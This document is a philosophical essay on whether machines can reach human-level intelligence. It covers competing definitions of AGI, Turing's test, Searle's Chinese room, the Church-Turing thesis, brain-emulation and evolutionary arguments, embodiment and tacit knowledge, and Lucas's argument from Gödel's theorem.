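# Whether machines can reach human-level intelligence, and what the answer implies for superintelligence

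## What is claimed, and by what standard

Human-level machine intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability of a machine to do the cognitive work people do at least as well as they do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" familiar, uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

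Claims about superintelligence usually run in two steps: machines can match human intelligence, and machines that match it can go on to exceed it by a wide margin. The best-known argument for the second step comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good starts from a machine that already outdoes its designers and leaves open whether anyone can build one. Because his argument doesn't support the first step, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) names that step separately, as the equivalence premise. Some work on superintelligence takes Good's starting point as given. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on artificial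 superintelligence (ASI), studies AI progress beyond the human level, whenever AI reaches it.

Chalmers sorts the philosophical objections to the equivalence premise by whether they deny that the brain is a machine, that anyone will be able to emulate it, or that an emulation would have a mind. Other critics accept all three claims and doubt only that today's systems are progressing toward human-level intelligence. Much of the disagreement, however, comes from people using "achievable" and "human-level" in different senses.

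### Three readings of "achievable"

Human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle if some artificial system, however built, could have it. It is possible in practice if people could build such a system with resources and knowledge they can obtain. It is possible with current methods if systems based on today's trained neural networks, especially language models, could achieve it. Language models are networks trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

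These readings have a logical order. If current methods suffice, human-level machine intelligence is possible in practice, and if it is possible in practice, it is possible in principle. Conversely, if it is impossible in principle, it is impossible in practice, and current methods cannot suffice. People talk past one another mostly by drawing these inferences in reverse.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a person who sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds each one good for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concludes that all machines must be like that. The observation is correct, but it covers only existing machines. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the imitation game, and no survey of the machines of 1950 could answer that.

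The slide from principle to practice is harder to spot, because the physics behind it is often good. Chalmers held that one can simulate the physical processes in a brain as closely as one likes, so his answer in principle was yes. He was more guarded about practice. In 2010 he thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. He had therefore already granted the objection that nobody knew how to write the program. Citing the physics doesn't show that such machines are coming soon, because it leaves out how to build them.

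The most common confusion at present is about current methods. After OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026 and suggested that AGI might have arrived, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), interviewed two of the researchers who had kept the idea of AGI alive when it was unfashionable. Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet; it would be more compact than a person, would have read less and would learn better. Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Neither man is a sceptic of human-level machines, though a reader could easily take them for sceptics. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and their circle fully expected machines to pass it.

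Some of the best-known arguments that machines can't match people, even in principle, rule out only a certain type of computer. Chalmers points out that the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that no algorithm captures human thought, still treats the brain as a mechanical system that uses unusual quantum processes. If Penrose is right, engineers might one day build an artificial system that uses the same processes, even if no digital computer could match a person.

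### Compared with whom, and at what

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Published definitions differ on all of them.

Definitions of human-level intelligence differ in which people they compare the machine with. Chalmers uses an average human, and Genewein and colleagues use the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would test these people and the machine on ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and record what share of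 the sample the machine beats on each. In ordinary talk, a machine just above the median on all ten and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would both pass for "human-level", although the first beats only about half of the sample on each faculty and the second beats almost everyone.

Human-level intelligence can also be defined by comparison with experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists, among existing definitions, the ability to carry out novel scientific research, from hypothesis to experiment, at or above the level of a human expert. Expert level is a natural standard for a single field but a strange one for all fields together, since no human is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues concede that a machine at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. So a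 person who uses "human-level" to mean "expert at everything" has included part of the step from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in the definition.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. The same review lists definitions based on work, such as doing "most economically valuable work" or performing most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Professions include nursing and plumbing, so on a plain reading these definitions cover physical as well as mental work. Turing deliberately excluded physical abilities, and Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about robotics aside. Definitions also differ in whether they require most tasks or all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale of generality, due to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in which a level-four system handles the majority of human cognitive domains and a level-five system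 handles every task in all of them. A single persistent weakness would therefore keep a system from reaching level five but not level four. Generality is also separate from level of ability, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google explained to Musser. He described a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

When comparing people with machines, it is easiest to forget to specify the conditions. Burnell and colleagues would give both the same instructions and tools, because a calculator changes what a person can do. Genewein and colleagues consider an extreme case. If people may use any technology they can invent, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit people to technology available in 2010. Under their standard, a superintelligence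 must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with those tools, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

Another question is whether it matters how a machine thinks. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which uses processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any method. A machine can have either without the other. Burnell and colleagues judge only what a system accomplishes. According to Aguilera Briones, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. By that definition, a machine could outscore everyone on familiar work and still fall short, which is close to Bach's complaint.

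With this many settings, one machine can receive both a "yes" and a "no" on the same evidence. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. One author did the scoring and nobody has repeated it, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight, but the differences among them follow almost directly from what the definitions measure.

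### "Human-level" as a social comparison

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, thinks the problem with "human-level intelligence" goes deeper than the lack of an agreed definition. He calls the term a "sociological comparison" that names no mathematical property. First, he argues, humans are not a fixed reference point, since people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the scores. Second, even the competence of a fixed group of people would not be general in any formal sense. People do well in the surroundings they grew up in and badly at, for instance, large-scale arithmetic. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that definitions modelled on human breadth contradict themselves because human intelligence is not general.

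Majumdar's formal version shows where the arbitrariness enters. He measures the generality of an agent $A$ as

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\,[\Pi(\tau,A;B)],$$

that is, the average score $\Pi$ that the agent earns with resources $B$ on tasks $\tau$, where $\mu$ fixes how much each task counts. Suppose there are only two tasks, arithmetic and conversation, with scores from 0 to 1. A machine scores 1.0 and 0.4, a person 0.2 and 0.9. If arithmetic has weight $w$, the machine averages $0.4 + 0.6w$ and the person $0.9 - 0.7w$, so the machine is ahead whenever $w$ exceeds about 0.38. Nothing about the machine or the person changes at that point. Only the weighting does.

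Mathematicians can set the weighting by definition. The Legg–Hutter score, which inspired Genewein and colleagues, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks (those that a step-by-step procedure can carry out), giving simpler tasks more weight. This yields a continuum of intelligence with a definite upper end. It does not show where people fall on that continuum, and Genewein and colleagues accept an informal threshold.

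The argument rules out a natural threshold on the scale of intelligence that machines must at some point cross. But Majumdar himself writes that strong claims about AGI, made without reference to particular tasks, are undefined rather than false. Once someone specifies the people, tasks, scoring and resources, comparing machines with people is an ordinary empirical matter, and the protocol of Burnell and colleagues is one way to do it. Such social comparisons are also useful, for example to an employer deciding between a person and a program.

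### Turing's behavioural test

Turing found the word "think" similarly vague and declined to define it. He remarked that an answer based on common usage would require an opinion poll. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

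Turing's test uses typed messages, which hide bodies and voices, and the questions can cover almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, which the respondent gets wrong by a hundred after a thirty-second pause. He conceded that one objection was very strong: a machine might lose the game because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. He answered that the objection doesn't matter if a machine plays the game well. Failing the test therefore proves little, even if passing it counts as evidence of thinking.

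Turing forecast in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of his test in 2025 and reported that judges took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. That exceeds the success rate Turing forecast, though it came about twenty-five years later than he expected. But five minutes of chat test very little of the cognitive work people do, and a system could pass while falling below the median person in learning or memory.

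### Intelligence, consciousness and the Chinese room

Some people think passing Turing's game misses the point, because the machine might have no inner life. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. The two-step claim is about intelligence in the sense of what a system can do, which is a separate question from whether the system is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that system. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

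*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presents the most famous version of the doubt about inner life. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The man follows the rules to match symbols by shape alone and pass other symbols out. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions about them, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, yet he understands no Chinese. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

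One common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only a component and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can insist that a subsystem inside him does understand it, but Searle thinks this assumes what is in dispute.

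Whether Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds makes no difference to whether machines can perform at human level, because Searle assumes perfect performance from the start. He argues against what he calls strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He has no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think. That conclusion denies machine intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding. Searle also does not rule out artificial minds, provided that they have the causal powers of a brain and not merely the right program.

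The Chinese room thought experiment cannot support the prediction, sometimes drawn from it, that programs will fail at hard tasks because they lack understanding, since the program in the room never fails. The prediction may be right, but only actual failures could support it. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He argues that systems whose outputs appear superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

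### What the evidence could settle

If intelligence is a matter of performance, different kinds of evidence on whether machines can reach the human level bear on different readings of "achievable". The argument that a brain is a physical system concerns possibility in principle. Even if correct, it doesn't show what resources a human-level machine would take or when one could be built. Arguments from Gödel's theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of formal systems, are used to deny that possibility. A sound proof of impossibility would settle all three readings for the type of machine it covered. Other mathematical arguments concern what is achievable in practice, and are meant to show that human intelligence is intractable to learn, meaning that the time or resources needed grow too fast to be feasible.

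Measurements of brains also bear on practice, because they can give a rough estimate of the resources needed to simulate a brain, though they don't show whether another route would need fewer. Experiments on creativity and case reports of machine discoveries test particular abilities that people have said machines lack. One well-documented success refutes the claim that no machine can do a task, whereas a failure is evidence only against the system tested and perhaps similar systems. Broad tests of ability give the most direct evidence on current methods, but their results depend on the people, tasks and conditions the testers chose. Surveys record what experts believe about all three readings, and their value as evidence depends on the experts' reasons.

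## The argument that a brain is a physical system

The main reason to think machines could in principle reach human-level intelligence is that the human brain, a physical system, already produces it. Chalmers builds two arguments on this fact, one about copying a brain and one about the process that made brains.

### The emulation argument

By emulation Chalmers means a simulation of a system's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce, approximately, how the system behaves. The argument runs as follows:

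1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something intervenes, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A nuclear war might intervene, or people might simply decide not to go ahead.

Chalmers uses "machine" broadly, to mean any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and nothing in biology sets the brain apart. His argument that the brain can be emulated rests partly on physics. If a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, it can emulate any machine by simulating the physics of its parts. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems, and he sees no limit to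 that progress. The claim that an emulation would be a human-level AI is nearly true by definition, since he measures intelligence by behaviour.

A Cartesian dualist would deny that the brain is a machine, because on this view nonphysical aspects of the mind affect what the brain does. If nobody could emulate or manufacture those aspects, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to doubt that a machine could reproduce its role. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

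Most other critics dispute whether a computer can simulate what a brain does. People often cite the Church-Turing thesis to settle this, but the thesis is about what can be computed by following a step-by-step procedure, not about which physical systems a computer can simulate.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently arrived at the Church-Turing thesis in the mid-1930s. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow it with only paper and pencil, and without any insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did such work for a living,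 and the thesis concerns what that person could calculate given unlimited time and paper.

The Church-Turing thesis therefore implies nothing about what machines in general can do, still less about brains. A clerk doing long division uses a brain, but it doesn't follow that the brain works in a similar way to long division. Searle nevertheless wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the arguments Church and Turing gave for their thesis don't support claims of this kind. The philosopher Jack Copeland uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the closely related mistake of treating the thesis as showing that mental processes are computable. The mistake is easy to make, and in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to an encyclopedia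 of the philosophy of science describes finding a perfect example in their own entry on artificial intelligence.

The various definitions of computability were all attempts to capture what a person can calculate by rote. Very different definitions pick out exactly the same functions, but this agreement is evidence only about such calculation, though some writers use it to extend the thesis to machines. One hypothetical machine that does more is the accelerating Turing machine, which performs each step in half the time of the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary Turing machine can do in every case. Nobody knows how to build one, but the obstacle is physical rather than logical.

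### Deutsch's physical principle

The emulation argument depends on a claim about physics. David Deutsch, the physicist who laid the foundations of quantum computation, proposed one in 1985. *Fundamental Physics and Computation* quotes his principle that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. A Turing machine cannot do this because, as Copeland and Shagrir explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019), continuous classical systems involve numbers that no Turing machine can write out. Deutsch introduced a universal quantum computer instead. A related version, due partly to Stephen Wolfram, holds only that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

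Copeland and Shagrir sort physical theses by strength into modest, bold and super-bold. The version with limited accuracy is a bold one.

| Thesis | What a Turing machine can do, if the thesis is true | Is it enough for the emulation argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1936) | Compute whatever a person can calculate by rote | No |
| Modest | Compute whatever any physical computing system computes | Only if the brain is a computing system |
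| Bold | Simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | Yes |
| Super-bold | Calculate every physical aspect of any physical system's behaviour | Yes, with much to spare |

The argument needs the bold thesis to hold only for brains, and even a slightly weaker claim would be enough, because an emulation only has to reproduce patterns of behaviour. If chance plays a part in what neurons do, a program that draws random numbers could still behave like a person, though it wouldn't say exactly what the original would have said.

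Results about undecidable problems in physics weaken the argument less than they might seem to. In 2015 Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material of a certain idealised type, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This is a problem for the super-bold thesis, but Copeland and Shagrir point out that each step of a Turing machine is computable even when it is undecidable whether the machine will ever halt, and a physical process may be similar. Emulating a brain requires running the process, which can be done without answering every question about its endless future.

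Copeland and Shagrir know of "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold thesis is false of the actual universe, but they think it premature to call it true. The premise about simulation is therefore an empirical hypothesis that nothing has so far refuted. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that Deutsch's principle helps with systems as complex as the brain. Penrose believes in non-algorithmic quantum processes, which would be a counterexample to the principle if they exist.

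### No date, no method and no cost

The premise that people will be able to emulate a brain before long combines two claims. One is that emulation is possible, which Deutsch's principle supports. The other is that people will manage it within centuries, for which Chalmers's only evidence is the general progress of science.

A simulation "to any specified degree of accuracy" may take any amount of time. Another hypothesis, the extended Church-Turing thesis, concerns speed. In one version, if some device computes a function in time $T(n)$ for an input of size $n$, a Turing machine can compute it in time $T(n)^k$ for some fixed $k$. Even if that is true, the simulation can be too slow to be useful. With $k = 3$, a calculation that takes the device a million steps could take the Turing machine $10^{18}$ steps. The thesis may also be false, since a quantum computer could factor large numbers much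 faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, though computer scientists disagree about whether this is a real counterexample.

The principle also doesn't show how much detail an emulation needs. According to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), the simplest model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. A model that divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the electrically realistic one. The computing power needed therefore varies by a factor of a million or more, and only work on real nervous systems can show which model is good enough.

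The argument also leaves the method open. Besides emulation, Chalmers considers artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand, and he doubts only the last. He concedes that every route had proved surprisingly hard and that the field had a long record of failed optimistic predictions.

### The evolutionary argument

The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence through physical processes alone, so people can produce it too, before long. Engineers have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

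Chalmers mentions that one way to resist this argument is to say that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck. Shulman and Bostrom show why that is hard to rule out. Suppose intelligence is so difficult to evolve that it appears on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Any intelligent beings would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere, because only the planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to observe the outcome. Because of this observation selection effect, our existence doesn't show directly that intelligence was easy to evolve.

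The objection does not affect the claim that machine intelligence is possible in principle, because if a blind physical process produced intelligence even once, even by luck, then physical processes can produce it. The objection could weaken the inference that engineers will find the task manageable, and how much depends on an unsettled question in probability.

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of whichever population exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms given heads and had a 1 per cent chance given tails, so

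$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at the room number. After you look, the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, our existence isn't evidence either way, because evolved observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether that was easy or hard. Under SIA, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, because easy evolution would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence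 to the contrary. But SIA also implies that if you give any positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain of it. Anyone who rejects SIA for that reason has to use the biological record to judge how hard evolution is.

The selection effect guarantees that we find human-level intelligence evolved once, but not that anything evolved twice or outside our own ancestry. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, had a very primitive nervous system, and octopuses went on to evolve memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately. These cases are evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. They are weaker evidence about the step from there to human-level intelligence.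 Shulman and Bostrom warn that nervous systems themselves evolved only once, that an octopus's way of thinking may not scale up, and that no other lineage has reached the human level.

The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require hundreds of very improbable steps. Suppose it required a sequence of $n$ "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they are complete by a fraction $f$ of the habitable period is about $f^n$. Humans appeared when roughly 80 per cent of Earth's habitable period had passed. With seven hard steps, only about $0.8^7$, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have produced intelligence that early, and with hundreds of steps almost none would. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in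 the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is mildly encouraging for engineers, since it suggests that the last stretch of evolution to human intelligence did not depend on a long series of improbable events.

Even if evolving intelligence was not especially hard, repeating the process on a computer might take more computing power than we can get. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the power needed to simulate the neurons of a billion years of animal evolution in one year. They assume $10^{25}$ neurons alive at a time and arrive at between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. (The per-neuron figures they list give about $10^{34}$ at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, and a century of progress at the pace of the time would have added about fifteen orders of magnitude. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste,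 for instance by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot tell whether this would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

One could instead argue that if evolution produced human-level intelligence by blind search, engineers will produce it by some cleverer method. But the evolutionary record doesn't justify that confidence in engineers, and as Shulman and Bostrom remark, someone who already had enough of it wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

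### The body and unwritten know-how

Some critics accept that brains are physical but argue that a program can't capture intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that no computational machine could emulate human cognition, because the brain does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. This was a serious objection when AI researchers were mostly trying to write such rules. Chalmers replies that the brain may be a mechanical system that relies on subsymbolic processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units, and that an artificial system could use them too. Today's language models are networks of this kind. Dreyfus may have been right about hand-written rules, but that is no reason to think machines in general will fail.

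Advocates of embodied cognition argue that machines have difficulty reaching human-level intelligence because they lack bodies. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on the work of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people use metaphor to build abstract concepts from bodily experience, as when we speak of grasping an idea. A system trained only on words might then lack the experience that gives those words their meaning. The question of whether a model's symbols are connected to anything besides other symbols is known as the symbol grounding problem.

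But a body is a physical system too, and engineers could give an emulated brain a simulated or robotic one. This answers the objection in principle but makes the project more expensive, perhaps much more. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that robots operating in real time might take millions of years to repeat important stages of evolution, and that simulating a world with complete microphysical accuracy would be infeasible. They doubt that intelligence needs such realistic surroundings.

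The computer scientist Peter Denning combines the two objections in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). He thinks AI went wrong in 1950, when Turing supposed that intelligence could exist without a body. His case rests on tacit knowledge, what people know but cannot put into words. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, this includes common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A virtuoso violinist can play beautifully and still be unable to tell a pupil how. Denning's other example is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, but he thinks these still didn't give expert systems the common sense they needed.

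Denning calls the argument that connects these examples the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can process. Nobody can encode tacit knowledge, because nobody can say what it consists of. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, so computers will not attain it.

The weak point is the assumption that someone must put a skill into words before a machine can have it. Cyc's staff had to state each fact before they could enter it, but nobody states the rules that a trained network ends up with. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs improve, and the resulting skill lies in those weights, in a form the network's makers usually cannot read. So a machine may be able to acquire a skill that nobody can articulate. Denning expects artificial neural networks to develop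 a tacit knowledge of their own, which humans will not understand. He therefore has to show that human tacit knowledge in particular is out of a machine's reach, and the fact that nobody can write it down is not enough to show this.

He does say that all we know about how people hold tacit knowledge is that it is embodied. If so, the knowledge is somewhere in a physical body, and an emulation that copied the body's workings in enough detail would copy the knowledge too, without anyone having to explain it.

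It is harder to say how much human know-how today's networks have picked up. Denning stresses that people use context to tell sarcasm from sincerity and to judge when to be tactful. Researchers have tested roughly this kind of ability by asking models what other people believe or intend. Bakshi reports that in a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 models did at least as well as people on most such tasks, though worse at recognising a faux pas. Later work traced that failure to overly cautious answers. But Shapira and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models did much worse when testers reworded the problems adversarially, which suggests that the models were not solving them quite as people do. Bakshi regards the evidence as unresolved.

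The reply based on trained networks also depends on the data, because a network can learn an unwritten skill only if the skill leaves some trace in what it is trained on. Conversation leaves an enormous amount of text, but a violinist's sense of how hard to press the bow leaves little trace in text and more in recordings or measurements from a robot's arm. Networks have learned some tacit skills, but this doesn't show that they can learn all of them or that enough data exists. Denning also argues that a robot could not grasp how a musician feels while playing, but this concerns consciousness more than performance.

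### Constraints at several levels

Dreyfus and Denning each name one thing that machines lack. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, thinks that the search for a single missing ingredient is a mistake. He lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He finds one of them, symbol grounding, in all four fields. To an AI researcher, ungrounded symbols refer only to other symbols. An anthropologist will note that human concepts develop from handling things. A lawyer would add that an agent whose words aren't connected to the shared world cannot be a witness or sign a contract. An economist would add that markets cannot coordinate through representations that don't correspond to anything real.

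Bakshi argues that these constraints are non-reducible, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. For example, coins, banknotes and bank records have no physical property in common that makes them money, so no law of physics can replace the laws of economics. Bakshi believes that the requirements of general intelligence are related in the same way, so progress on one level is not, by itself, progress on the others. He concludes that neither a single design advance nor scaling up current systems alone can produce AGI.

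The conclusion doesn't follow from non-reducibility alone. Physics cannot define money, yet a printing press, which is a physical device, can make it. Likewise, one training process might satisfy requirements that belong to different sciences, even if no single science can describe them all. Evolution was not directed at law or economics, but it eventually produced creatures that practise both, though only after a long history of culture. Fodor's idea also slightly supports the opposing view, because it implies that very different physical things can play the same role.

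Bakshi acknowledges that his list has limits. Humans are his only example of general intelligence, so he tries to include only the properties that any such intelligence would need and leave out those that people merely happen to have. He expects some of the constraints to turn out to be reducible, or to be met by designs already under development. He also attaches five predictions to the theory, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it. The dispute is then about what current methods can achieve, and tests of actual systems bear on that more directly than the philosophy of the special sciences does.

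## Arguments from Gödel's theorem

The emulation argument works only if a computer can simulate what a brain does. The best-known attempt to prove that no computer can do this starts from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the attempt succeeds, no digital computer can fully match a human mathematician, regardless of its speed or program.

### What Gödel proved

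A formal system consists of a precise language for mathematical statements, a set of axioms to start from, and rules for deriving further statements. The axioms and rules must be so exact that a machine could check any proof line by line without understanding it. A machine could also print every provable statement if it ran forever. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

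According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, for any consistent formal system $F$ that contains enough arithmetic, there is a true statement that $F$ cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct one. He gave every formula and proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. We can then calculate whether proof number $y$ proves formula number $x$, much as we can calculate whether $y$ is divisible by $x$.

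The sentence also has to refer to itself. Filling the gap in a formula with the formula's own number produces a sentence. Let $d(n)$ be the number of the sentence produced this way from formula number $n$. Let $m$ be the number of the formula "the sentence numbered $d(x)$ has no proof in $F$", where $x$ marks the gap. Filling its gap with $m$ gives "the sentence numbered $d(m)$ has no proof in $F$". By the definition of $d$, this sentence is itself the one numbered $d(m)$, so it states that it has no proof in $F$. Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of $F$, or $G(F)$.

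Suppose $F$ proved $G(F)$. That proof would have a number, and a calculation within $F$ would confirm that the number belongs to a proof of $G(F)$. $F$ would then prove both $G(F)$ and its negation, which can't happen if $F$ is consistent. So $G(F)$ has no proof in $F$, and since $G(F)$ states that it has no such proof, it is true.

The reasoning fails without consistency, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence. The reasoning establishes only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G(F)$ is true, and $F$ can prove this conditional too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent $F$ cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Solomon Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic proves $G(F)$ equivalent to the statement that $F$ is consistent. Anyone who claims to outdo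 $F$ by seeing that $G(F)$ is true must therefore know that $F$ is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that the theorem proves minds cannot be machines:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has only a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. One can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system.
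2. Whatever the machine can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of that system.
3. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So a person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

If a critic responds by adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even if the critic adds a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever, the enlarged system is still a formal system, and Gödel's method works on it too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must specify one machine and stick to it, and Lucas then looks for something that machine cannot do.

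Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He said that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that outwitting one machine is not the same as outwitting all machines at once. Lucas replies that he is claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior, and that one difference is enough to show this. The reply is fair, but it makes his conclusion much less important. He accepts that machines may one day outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and he calls the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. A machine whose only weakness was its own Gödel sentence would be human-level by almost any standard based on performance.

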